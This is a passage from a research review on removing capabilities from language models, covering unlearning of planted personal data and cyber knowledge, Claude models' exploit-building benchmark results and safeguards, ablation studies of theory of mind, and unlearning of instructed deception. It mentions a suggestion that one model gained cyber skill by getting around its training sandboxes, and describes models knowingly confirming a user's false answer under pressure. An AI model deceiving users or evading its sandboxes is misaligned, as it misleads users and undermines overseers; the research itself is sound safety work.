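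In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of 1,200 invented people in models with one and seven billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own random 5% of the weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. Three groups made up the forget set and the other three the retain set. Because the researchers knew which weights held each group's details, they could check whether an unlearning method had changed the right ones. Their precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight assigned to the forget groups shows a stronger sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so a method that targeted weights at random would score about 0.5.

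Two methods that search for the right weights, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, scored 0.50. SimNPO, which doesn't search, scored about 0.515, although it removed the details well. When the researchers specified which weights GradDiff, a simple method, should change, it scored about 0.91 and removed the details about as thoroughly as SimNPO. It also did far less damage. When email addresses were removed from the larger model, accuracy on MMLU fell by 1.5 points with this version of GradDiff and by 28.8 with SimNPO.

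To test whether the removals lasted, Boglioni and colleagues trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other people, then asked for each forgotten detail 200 times. The informed method leaked the fewest email addresses. But for phone and driving-licence numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery equally well despite changing the wrong weights, so precision can't be the only reason a removal lasts. The comparison also changes two things at once, since SimNPO and GradDiff differ in both their training objectives and their access to the weights.

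Forget–retain overlap may explain why targeting the right location reduced damage here but made no difference for Lee, Hwang and colleagues. In their models, the vectors that stored the authors to be forgotten already helped store the retained authors, so even a perfectly aimed change could damage both. Boglioni and colleagues put the retained people's details in different weights. A direct test would plant the same facts in shared weights in one model and in separate weights in another, and apply the same location-informed method to both.

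## Cyber skills: what general coding ability brings back

When Roland and colleagues deleted the cybersecurity module from a small model, it lost most of its ability to predict text about computer security. Even before the deletion, though, the model could not have broken into a computer, because an attack takes skill as well as facts. An attacker needs to know facts such as what a particular security tool does, but also needs the skill to read an unfamiliar program, notice a mistake in it and work out how an intruder could exploit it. Researchers have tried to remove the facts from small models, with mixed results. Most of the evidence on the skill comes from Anthropic's commercial models, and it suggests that much of the skill comes with general coding ability.

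### Removing the facts

The WMDP benchmark includes multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity as well as biology. *AGTAO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that made the benchmark, uses the cybersecurity questions to compare eleven unlearning methods on Zephyr, the model with seven billion weights. The table gives accuracy for some of these methods. Guessing scores 25% on every test, and the last three columns come from MMLU.

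| Method | WMDP cyber | All MMLU subjects | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44.0 | 58.1 | 50 | 65 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 24.7 | 15 | 24 |
| NPO | 43.2 | 57.2 | 47 | 65 |
| GradDiff | 29.9 | 57.5 | 49 | 37 |
| RMU | 28.2 | 57.1 | 49 | 45 |
| Latent adversarial training | 26.4 | 55.9 | 50 | 46 |
| Projected gradients | 32.5 | 57.8 | 50 | 62 |
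| AGTAO | 25.3 | 58.3 | 51 | 68 |

GradDiff, RMU and latent adversarial training hardly affected the model's computer science score, but they lowered its score in computer security, the subject closest to the forget set, by 19 to 28 points. RMU had a similar effect in biology, where it mostly preserved the model's performance in college biology but severely reduced it in virology.

The last two methods avoided most of this damage. Both compare the weight changes that would help forgetting with those that would help retention. If g_F and g_R are the gradients of the forgetting and retention losses, AGTAO adds the penalty

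R = [ (1 − cos(g_F, g_R)) / 2 ]^γ when g_F · g_R < 0, and 0 otherwise

The cosine is negative when the two goals pull the same weights in opposite directions. The bracket is 0.8 at a cosine of −0.6 and 0.55 at −0.1, and there is no penalty once the conflict disappears. The exponent γ sets how sharply the penalty grows. The method therefore responds directly to a form of forget–retain overlap. When Li and colleagues left this penalty out of a test on TOFU's invented authors, the score for retained abilities fell from 0.59 to 0.39. So hazardous facts can probably be removed without the damage that RMU does to the model's knowledge of computer security.

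The gain from 65 to 68 means little, since the computer security test has only 100 questions. The table also doesn't show how long the removal lasts, because Li and colleagues ran their relearning test on TOFU. *The WMDP Benchmark* had already reported that fine-tuning on cybersecurity text restored the cyber score after RMU.

A model can score low on cyber questions without having any knowledge removed. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, lowered Zephyr's cyber score from 43.1% to 26.5% without changing its weights. Their program compares each question with stored summaries of the forget text. If the question is similar enough, the program rotates the model's activations away from the direction associated with that text. The general-knowledge score fell by less than a point, and both results were slightly better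 than RMU's. But all the cyber knowledge is still in the weights, and anyone who has them can run the model without the rotation, so Turani and colleagues recommend the method only for models whose weights stay private.

### How low the score should go

Some of the WMDP cyber questions don't test dangerous knowledge. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, had people rate a sample of 128 and judged 20 harmless. One is about which command changes a file's permissions, which any computing student might need to know. A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge should still answer such questions as well as before.

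Easley and Farquhar used this to estimate the score that a perfect removal would produce. Their model, Gemma 2 with nine billion weights, began at 58%. If it guesses on the 108 dangerous questions and keeps its old accuracy on the 20 harmless ones, its score is

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

The harmless questions are also the easier ones. If the model gets all 20 right, the figure rises to (27 + 20)/128, or about 37%. The paper's own method brought the model down to 37%.

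The same calculation for Zephyr, which started at 44%, gives about 28%. RMU's score of 28.2% nearly matches that. AGTAO's 25.3%, the lowest score in the table, is below it and may therefore reflect the loss of some harmless knowledge, although Li and colleagues count it as the best result.

The estimate is rough because it comes from a sample of only 128 questions. The true share of harmless questions could plausibly be from 10% to 23%, which would put Gemma's floor between 28% and 33%. Easley and Farquhar also set the standard by which their 37% looks close to ideal. A model could reach 37% by answering every harmless question correctly, or by missing several of them and retaining some dangerous knowledge. Scoring the harmless and dangerous questions separately would show which had happened.

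Their method changes how the model represents a request. A classifier predicts from the model's activations whether a question belongs to the forget set, and training alters the model until those predictions become unreliable. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that the knowledge may still be in the model in a form the model can't express, and that the method doesn't stop an attacker who can fine-tune the model.

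### Why the skill is harder to leave out

A model that has never read about a biological virus has to get the facts from outside its training. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions well once O'Brien and colleagues put the relevant abstract in the prompt. In computer security, the model often already has the equivalent of that abstract, because the program it is examining contains the flaw. It doesn't need to know about the flaw beforehand if it can read the code closely enough to see what goes wrong.

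Programmers want models that notice when code mishandles its input. A model that can't do this is a poor debugger as well as a poor attacker, so removing the skill would probably damage ordinary programming. This argument is based on the nature of the task and still needs evidence from inside a network. If it is right, we should expect high forget–retain overlap, and also a kind of derivability in which the model works out a procedure instead of a fact.

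Anthropic's rules for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reflect the same difficulty. They control how people use the model's cyber skills, which stay in its weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), any user may ask the model to look for security flaws in source code, because finding bugs is a core part of writing secure software. The company blocks the same search in compiled programs, which computers can run but people can't easily read, because attackers are more likely to want that. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious requests to a second model, which helps decide whether to block them.

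### Three Claude models

Anthropic has also tried to limit the skill during training. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, largely because the model could find and exploit security flaws. Nine days later it released Claude Opus 4.7. Bathgate's ITPro article, *'We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities'*, quotes the company as saying it tried to "differentially reduce" that model's cyber capabilities during training. Measuring the effect would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without those efforts.

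The next model in the series, Claude Opus 4.8, came out in May. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes it as somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests when its safeguards are off. It was also better at nearly everything else. The cyber gain looks like a partial return if Anthropic had stopped holding the skill back, but if Anthropic was still doing so, the skill grew despite that effort.

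Opus 5 followed in July, and Anthropic says more explicitly that it did not deliberately train this model on cybersecurity tasks. It attributes any cyber skill the model has to general improvement. Opus 5 is therefore a rough natural experiment on how much of the skill appears when a developer doesn't teach it. Anthropic compared it with Opus 4.8 and with Claude Mythos 5, the stronger successor to Mythos Preview, with safeguards off.

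In the Firefox test, the model receives a collection of crashes from an old version of the browser and has to turn one into a working exploit. Anthropic ran 250 trials. OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic built from a Google project of the same name, covers 228 up-to-date open-source projects and gives the model a starting point but no hint about where a flaw might be. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code and counts how many of 16 stages towards a complete exploit the model reaches. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, simulates operations with many dependent steps. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

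The last column shows how far Opus 5 moved from Opus 4.8's result towards Mythos 5's.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz: targets with top score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox: trials with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
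| ExploitBench: average stages reached | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

Opus 5 produced about six times as many full Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8 and found flaws in about twice as many OSS-Fuzz targets. Leaving cyber tasks out of training would not have kept the model's cyber skill low.

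### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The skill rose unevenly. Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws in OSS-Fuzz but fell well short at turning flaws into complete exploits. Entanglement may explain the difference. Finding a flaw is close to debugging, which coding models do constantly in training. Few programmers ever need to build an exploit, so general training should help less with that.

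Difficulty alone would produce much the same pattern. A complete exploit takes more steps than a crash, and a weaker model usually falls further behind on longer tasks. The scores for partial success may also be close to the highest achievable. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both scored near 80% on OSS-Fuzz, and the remaining targets may be hard for reasons largely unrelated to the difference between the two models.

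In the Firefox test, the model starts with crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found, and only has to choose a promising one and develop it. The results are therefore weaker evidence of skill at finding flaws than they seem, though Anthropic reads the partial-progress figures as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good at this as Mythos 5. OSS-Fuzz is better evidence because the model has to find the flaw itself.

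The 250 Firefox trials also depend on very few bugs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that almost every successful run of that model relied on the same two bugs, whichever crashes it started from. When Anthropic removed them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better, apparently because it stopped wasting effort on bugs it could recognise as promising but couldn't exploit. A jump from 22 successes to 131 could therefore come largely from learning to handle one or two difficult bugs, and the success rate would then be a poor measure of general exploit-building ability.

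The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap when it tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated networks. In results that Anthropic reproduces, the institute judged that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a version with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. Neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 completed a simulation of an industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

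These simulations should be at least as demanding as the nine CyScenarioBench challenges, where Mythos 5 was clearly ahead. The results may disagree because the institute builds its networks around common weaknesses, such as outdated software and reused passwords, so a model may need to write fewer original exploits to get through them. With only ten attempts per network, 3 successes against none could also easily be chance. The institute cautions that its networks are small and have no defenders who respond to an attack. It concluded that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly secured company networks once it has access to them.

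### Omission is neither filtering nor unlearning

The comparison shows something about what general training brings with it, but it is a weak test of removal. Anthropic left cyber tasks out of its deliberate training, but it did not report removing security writing from the text the model learned from. O'Brien and colleagues did remove text about biological threats. Opus 5 had presumably learned many of the relevant facts anyway, since public text contains a lot about software flaws and ordinary coding tasks include fixing them. Some of its skill may also have come from other models, because its training data included text they had generated.

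Some of the test answers may have been public. By April 2026, Anthropic was describing the Firefox bugs as fixed in the next version of the browser, and Opus 5's training data runs to May, so the model could have read about the fixes. This doesn't explain the OSS-Fuzz result as easily, because that test uses software with the known flaws already patched.

The three models differ in much more than their cyber training. Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at coding, computer use and long projects, all of which help with an attack. These differences make the comparison useful for testing whether general ability is enough, but they also mean that nobody can tell how much better Opus 5 would have been with cyber training, or how much worse without any security text. The Mythos models are also larger than the Opus ones, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Mythos #3*, so the remaining gap in exploit-building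 could come from size alone.

A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same data, but leave all security text and tasks out of one copy's training. Researchers could then compare the copies' coding and cyber skills, and measure how much further training the filtered copy needed to catch up. The protein study used this design with models of up to 3 billion weights. A cyber test would need far larger models, because small ones can't do the tasks at all. Few organisations could pay to train the second copy.

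### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

A dispute about an earlier model, Mythos Preview, is also relevant. The model was much better at security work than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a short description, Anthropic reports a score of 0.83 for Mythos Preview and 0.67 for Opus 4.6. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks and that the skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

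One AI researcher outside the company suspects otherwise. On this view, Anthropic probably trained Mythos Preview directly on attacking and defending software, by trial and error with rewards for success. Such training would be easy to set up, because there is plenty of open-source software to practise on and checking that an attack worked is much easier than inventing one. The researcher also argues that when a model leaps ahead in one skill, the usual cause is training aimed at that skill. The researcher has no inside information and calls the idea highly speculative. (A third suggestion, in the forum post *Is Mythos good at cyber because it kept hacking Anthropic's sandboxes*, is that the model picked up the skill incidentally by getting around restrictions in its training environments.)

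The size of the leap depends on the skill measured. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI considers it unclear how much the model advanced at finding flaws. Companies with access to it reported far more serious flaws than before, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, confirmed one minor flaw from Mythos Preview's findings and rejected four others as false alarms. Earlier AI tools had apparently already found most of curl's flaws.

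The AI Security Institute called Mythos Preview a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. It noted that two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

A sudden leap in cyber skill, like Mythos Preview's, is poor evidence that a developer trained for it. Opus 5 made a large jump within two months of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says it did so without deliberate cyber training. Mythos Preview's leap also came with large gains in software engineering and reasoning, which could explain the improvement in cyber skill.

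But the Mythos models may still have had targeted training in exploit-building, where Epoch AI found Mythos Preview's clearest advance and where Opus 5 falls furthest behind Mythos 5 in most of Anthropic's tests. Their greater size would also produce this pattern. The cause matters to a developer who wants a model that is good at programming but weak at cyberattacks. If the gap comes from targeted training, leaving that training out holds back exploit-building, the more dangerous half of the skill, at least for a while. If it comes from size, the next Opus model of similar size to Mythos should close the gap even if nobody intends it to.

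## Social reasoning: what else fails when it is ablated

Attacking software draws on ordinary coding ability, so the skill is hard to leave out of a coding model. Social reasoning might also depend on general abilities. Researchers have studied this mainly by ablating the parts of a model that seem to matter for social tasks and checking what else gets worse.

Much of this work concerns theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe, want and know. Without it, a model would have difficulty misleading anyone on purpose, though a developer can also try to remove only the deceptive behaviour.

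### A false-belief test

Psychologists test theory of mind with stories in which someone is mistaken. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of James, who puts his car keys in a drawer and goes out to exercise. While he is out, Linda moves them to a key cabinet. When James comes back, he will look in the drawer because he thinks the keys are still there. A model that only tracks where the keys are will predict that he looks in the cabinet.

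Control versions change one detail so that James's belief is correct. He watches Linda move the keys, she phones to tell him, or she leaves them where they are. A model can then get the right answer by tracking only where the keys are.

### Altering a few weights in a hundred thousand

To find the weights that such stories depend on, Wu and colleagues gave every weight θᵢ a sensitivity score,

Sᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ)²

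where ℓⱼ is the model's loss on the last token of story j. A high score means that a small change to the weight would affect the answers a lot. They took the highest-scoring weights in each matrix and replaced them with the average of the matrix's other weights.

Ablating the chosen weights lowered theory-of-mind scores but also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Wu and colleagues suspected that many of these weights were essential for language in general, which would be a case of forget–retain overlap. They therefore scored the weights again on ordinary web text and did not ablate any that ranked high both times.

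The remaining weights made up between about 0.0002% and 0.005% of each matrix, depending on the model. Altering 0.001% of the weights in a model with eight billion would change about 80,000 of them. The table shows the effect on six of the 15 models. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about ordinary text, and a perplexity of 6 is like choosing evenly among six tokens.

| Model | Theory-of-mind score | Perplexity |
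|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7 → 49.0 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 → 50.9 | 6.25 → 6.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.6 → 42.9 | 7.82 → 7.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.9 → 43.4 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 38.3 → 38.1 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 → 63.4 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

Altering the same number of random weights had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues call the rise in perplexity marginal, which is accurate for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. But the perplexity of Llama 3 8B rose most of the way to that of the 3B model, which has less than half as many weights. The falls in the theory-of-mind scores also somewhat overstate the method's effect, because Wu and colleagues tried 25 settings on each model and reported the one that lowered the score most.

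### Social knowledge or keeping track

Averaged over the 14 models other than Jamba, the published scores fell by about a fifth on both the false-belief stories (from about 41 to 32) and the control stories (from 63 to 50). If the altered weights held the understanding that people can be wrong, scores on the false-belief stories should have fallen much more than scores on the controls.

Most of the altered models also became worse at repeating passages of 2 to 100 tokens, especially the longer ones. Wu and colleagues describe this as a test of locating words in context, but the score counts how many of the original tokens appear anywhere in the copy, so it doesn't measure whether the model kept them in order. Accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, also fell in most models. It fell more in subjects such as logical fallacies and moral scenarios than in global facts or high-school mathematics,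 where some models improved. Wu and colleagues suggest that the models kept most of their long-term memory and lost something more like short-term memory.

The altered weights are in a plausible place for that. In an attention layer, each token has a query and a key, and one token attends to another more strongly when the dot product of its query with the other's key is large. The alteration changed weights most in the matrices that compute queries and keys. All the models except Jamba add information about word order at this point through rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a pair that turns by ω per token, with q at position i and k at position j,

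R(iω)q · R(jω)k = q · R((j − i)ω)k

where R is a rotation. Suppose a pair turns by 10° per token. A query at position 7 turns by 70° and a key at position 4 by 40°. The difference is 30°, and it would be the same at positions 107 and 104, so the dot product depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where they sit in the text.

Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly, and activations tend to be largest in certain slow ones. The sensitive weights clustered around these slow pairs. Many attention heads normally put their spare attention on the first token of the text, and altering the sensitive weights disrupted this. Where attention had shifted, the average angle between the queries and the first token's key had widened from 66.5° to 69.2°. Together with a slight shortening of both vectors, this lowers a typical dot product from about 21.8 to 17.7. The spare attention then went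 to other tokens, such as commas. A model that attends to the wrong words will make mistakes on texts that involve no people, as well as on questions about where James left his keys.

Jamba has no rotary encoding, and no setting lowered its theory-of-mind score. This fits the explanation, but Jamba is only one model. It also combines transformer layers with a quite different design called Mamba, so either difference could explain the result.

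Damage to the mechanisms a model uses to follow a text fits the evidence better than a loss of specifically social knowledge. Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says in a Stevens Institute of Technology news release that models use these patterns of word position to form internal "beliefs" and make social inferences. That may well be true, but models presumably use the same patterns to follow a recipe, and the experiment did not isolate a part specific to social reasoning.

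A more direct comparison replaces the mistaken person with an outdated picture. If someone photographs the keys in the drawer and Linda then moves them, the photograph still shows the drawer. The puzzle has the same structure but involves no beliefs. Sahin (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, an undergraduate thesis, tested a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on pairs of belief and photograph puzzles. A group of attention heads in the middle layers tracked the mismatch between an earlier representation and the present state of the world, and they affected the answer whether the representation was a belief or a photograph. A separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. Sahin concludes that the model reuses a general mechanism for detecting such mismatches. The thesis covers only one model, but its findings are consistent with the results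 from the control stories.

### Borrowing a test from brain scans

Neuroscientists use the same contrast to find the brain regions involved in theory of mind. They scan people reading false-belief stories and outdated-photograph stories, then look for regions that are more active during the false-belief stories. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tried this on language models, treating each number that one layer passes to the next as a unit.

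The researchers began with language, comparing sentences with lists of made-up words. Setting the most selective 1% of units to zero severely damaged the language abilities of all ten models they tested, while zeroing random units did far less damage. Afterward, Mistral continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". The researchers point out that a model damaged this way can't do any task presented as text, so language units are about as entangled with the model's other abilities as they could be.

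The same method gave weaker results for theory of mind. Units were selected using ten stories of each kind, and ten models, all with 13 billion weights or fewer, were tested on questions about objects that someone moves. Ablating the selected units did significantly more harm than ablating random units in only four of the models.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 language models and three theory-of-mind benchmarks. Ablating the selected units did no significantly greater harm than ablating random units or the least active ones. The researchers also selected units by comparing hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. Ablating these lowered scores on all three benchmarks more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did.

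The result could mean that arithmetic and theory of mind share structure, or that the method picks the wrong units. Ten stories of each kind is a small sample, and a unit can be active during a story without affecting the answer. Jamaa and colleagues take the result mainly as a reason to doubt the method.

### Beliefs and implied meanings

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used many more stories and asked instead whether models use the same parts for theory of mind and for pragmatic understanding. Pragmatic understanding is working out what a speaker means, which often differs from what their words literally say, as when someone stuck in traffic says they'll be early. It seems to require some idea of what the speaker thinks.

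The researchers first tested 48 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatic ones. The correlation between the two average scores was 0.68, so a linear fit on one score explains about 46% of the variation in the other. Larger models are better at both, which would produce a correlation even if the two abilities were unrelated. After adjusting for size and fine-tuning, theory-of-mind scores still predicted pragmatic scores better than two tests of basic language did. But general reasoning ability could raise both scores, and the comparison didn't include a measure of it.

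The researchers then ran ablation experiments on 20 of the models. GPT-5 wrote stories in the style of four earlier brain-scan experiments, 100 for each type of story. One set was about false beliefs and unfulfilled desires, a second about deception and irony, a third about people who knowingly cause harm, and a fourth about economic games. In one of the games, Nora has 20 euros to divide with Ben and means to offer him half, but a glitch turns the offer into 1 euro and Ben rejects it. One question is about what Ben believes about Nora, and the comparison question is about how much money he will have. Since the story is the same both times, only the question can cause a difference in activity.

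For each set, Tsvilodub and colleagues found the units whose activity differed most between the social items and the comparison items, up to 1% of all units, and set them to zero. As a control, they ablated the same number of units whose activity hardly differed between the two.

The table shows the estimated loss of accuracy. The figures come from a statistical model and are not percentage points. "Extra" is the loss minus the loss in the control, so a negative figure means that ablating the control units reduced accuracy more.

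| Stories used to select units | Theory of mind: loss | Extra | Pragmatics: loss | Extra | Basic language: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic games | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| False beliefs and desires | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Deception and irony | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Knowing harm | 0.19 | −0.11 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| All four sets together | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

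The first two rows support the idea that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning share mechanisms. The researchers selected units without using any of the pragmatic tests, but ablating those units affected pragmatic performance about as much as theory of mind. A stricter way of selecting units from the false-belief stories gave smaller effects in the same direction.

The other rows show no clear extra harm. The result for deception and irony is especially hard to explain, because those stories are the most like the pragmatic tests, and Tsvilodub and colleagues call it puzzling. Averaged over every way of selecting units, the loss in theory of mind was 0.25, but only 0.06 of that was extra. Roughly three-quarters of the loss also occurred when the researchers ablated units that hardly distinguished the two kinds of story.

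The combined results supported five of the six predictions that the researchers had derived from the idea of shared mechanisms. The unsupported prediction was that ablation would harm pragmatic understanding more than basic language. The estimated difference was in the predicted direction, at 0.17, but its plausible range ran from −0.07 to 0.41. The range is probably so wide because only two benchmarks measured basic language. Ablating the units selected using the game stories had the largest effects on social tasks, and these were also the only units whose ablation clearly harmed basic language.

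### Boxes and analogies

Tsvilodub and colleagues gave 13 of the models two more tests that involve little or no social reasoning. In the first, which tests entity tracking, the model is given a description of what is in each of several boxes and has to state the contents of one. In the second, it has to draw analogies between words or between stories.

For most sets of stories, including the two that had worked, ablation harmed entity tracking more than theory of mind or pragmatic understanding. Performance on analogies fell less or followed a different pattern, so the damage was not simply a general loss of reasoning. The researchers suggest that theory of mind and pragmatic understanding both rely on entity tracking and on mechanisms for social reasoning.

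Their results support the first part of that suggestion better than the second. If the ablated units had mainly represented other people's minds, a question about boxes should have been the least affected. If the units instead track which object is where, that would explain the losses on all three kinds of test. It would also fit the weights that Wu and colleagues altered and the attention heads that Sahin found. However, the three studies looked at different parts of the network, and nobody has checked whether those parts belong to one mechanism.

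### Evidence for separate social neurons

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, reach a different conclusion. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each problem came in two versions with different answers, such as "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition". They scored each neuron in the feed-forward layers by

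(z_original − z_alternative) × ∂M/∂z

where z is the neuron's activation and M measures the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores high only if it responds to the difference between the versions and also influences the answer. Selecting units by activity alone, as the brain-scan method does, leaves out the second condition.

They took the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another task, set those neurons' activations to what they would have been on the alternative version. The table shows the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

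| Neurons selected for a task in | Other tasks of the same kind | Tasks of the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Han and colleagues conclude that models develop separate groups of neurons for the four kinds of task, much as the human brain has separate networks for them. This evidence suggests that a developer could disable a model's social reasoning with little effect on its other abilities.

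The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating its neurons did four times as much damage to other social tasks as to non-social tasks, but this was the only kind of task where the difference was not statistically significant. Randomly shuffling the task labels would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time. Social tasks did share significantly more neurons with one another than with other tasks.

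The tasks also barely test theory of mind in the narrow sense. Three of the nine social ones are about emotions, two about moral or social norms, and two about relationships such as who is whose boss. Only one is about beliefs, and it has questions such as whether Ali believes that a candle is in the bakery after seeing it there, which don't require tracking an outdated belief. Recognising that a winner feels happy may well use different neurons from remembering that James never saw his keys move, so the two sets of results need not conflict.

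Ablation also became less selective as the researchers ablated more neurons. In a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons lowered accuracy by 15.0 points on tasks of the same kind and 1.2 points on the others, averaged over all four kinds of task. Ablating the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43.0 and 16.6 points. Removing most of an ability would therefore do much more damage to other abilities than the small ablations suggest.

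Even the 7.9 points may overstate how much the selected neurons contribute to social ability. Giving a neuron the activation for the opposite situation removes its usual contribution and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues set the neurons to zero in the same Qwen model, scores fell by only 1.5 points on social tasks and 0.6 on other tasks.

### No test of lasting removal

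Wu, AlKhamissi, Jamaa, Tsvilodub, Han and their colleagues all measured what their models could do straight after the ablation. None of them trained the models further to see whether social reasoning returned, tried to remove it with an unlearning method, or filtered it out of the training data. Their experiments are therefore evidence about collateral loss but not about how long a removal would last. In Lo and colleagues' experiment, the ability to label place names moved to other neurons within two passes of retraining, and social reasoning might do the same.

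Filtering social reasoning out of the training data would be difficult because there is no obvious set of documents to leave out. Novels, news reports and ordinary conversations all describe people who want things and make mistakes. A model trained without them would also miss much of the language, so it would be a poor control for a relearning test.

A smaller experiment could still help show what ablation removes. Researchers could retrain an ablated model on descriptions of boxes and their contents, with no people in them, and then test it on false-belief stories. An intact model given the same training would serve as the control. If the ablated model improved much more on the stories than the intact one did, the ablation had probably removed entity tracking. If it got better at boxes but still failed the stories, that would be stronger evidence than any of these studies provides that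 the ablation had removed something specifically social.

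## Deception and toxic language: removing a behaviour while the knowledge stays

Developers often want to change what a model tends to do without removing what it knows. For example, they may want it to keep its theory of mind but not use it to mislead people.

*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) treats deception as a tendency of this kind, and defines it as a model asserting something that it doesn't itself hold true. One of the paper's models answered a question about Concorde correctly when asked neutrally. When instructed to please the user, it stated the truth again in its written reasoning but then settled on the user's wrong guess. Unlearning has to remove the link between a situation and a response, because forgetting the fact about Concorde would make this model worse.

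The situation reaches the model through its system prompt, the text that a company using the model places before the conversation. Honest instructions arrive the same way, such as a request to keep a surprise party secret or to answer in three bullet points. A model that stops responding to its system prompt will stop deceiving on instruction, but it will also stop following these honest instructions.

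Removing a model's habit of flattery isn't unlearning under the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, because nobody can list the training documents that taught the habit. They add that habits learned from such documents can extend well beyond the original examples.

### The same question with and without pressure

Tang and Khanna used two models with 32 billion weights each, QwQ-32B and a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 (R1). Both write out their reasoning before they answer. Each training example pairs a question asked under pressure with the same question asked neutrally. R1 correctly said Darwin when asked which Australian town the Japanese bombed in February 1942. When the system prompt told it to agree with the user, and the user suggested Sydney, it confirmed Sydney and cited a submarine attack in May.

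The researchers kept a pair only if the model's answer changed in this way. They found 1,359 pairs for R1 and 2,760 for QwQ, and trained on 500. A minority came from MASK, a benchmark that gives the model a role with a motive to lie, such as a Purdue Pharma spokesperson answering questions about OxyContin. But nearly all the test questions were of the Sydney kind, so the main results cover only one form of deception, measuring how often a model gives in to a user when told to.

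### Leaving the deception or ignoring the context

NPO makes the deceptive answer less probable without specifying what should replace it. On R1 it left half of the deception in place. On QwQ deception fell to 2.5%, but the model gave the right answer under pressure only 22% of the time, compared with 73% when asked neutrally. In 20 of the 25 QwQ answers the researchers checked, the false claim was gone but the flattery remained, as in one that told the user that their intuition was "*so close* to the truth!"

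The other standard approach, which Tang and Khanna call counterfactual distillation, does specify a replacement. It trains the model to respond under pressure as it originally did without any. If x is the question, c⁺ the pressured context and c⁻ the neutral one, the aim is

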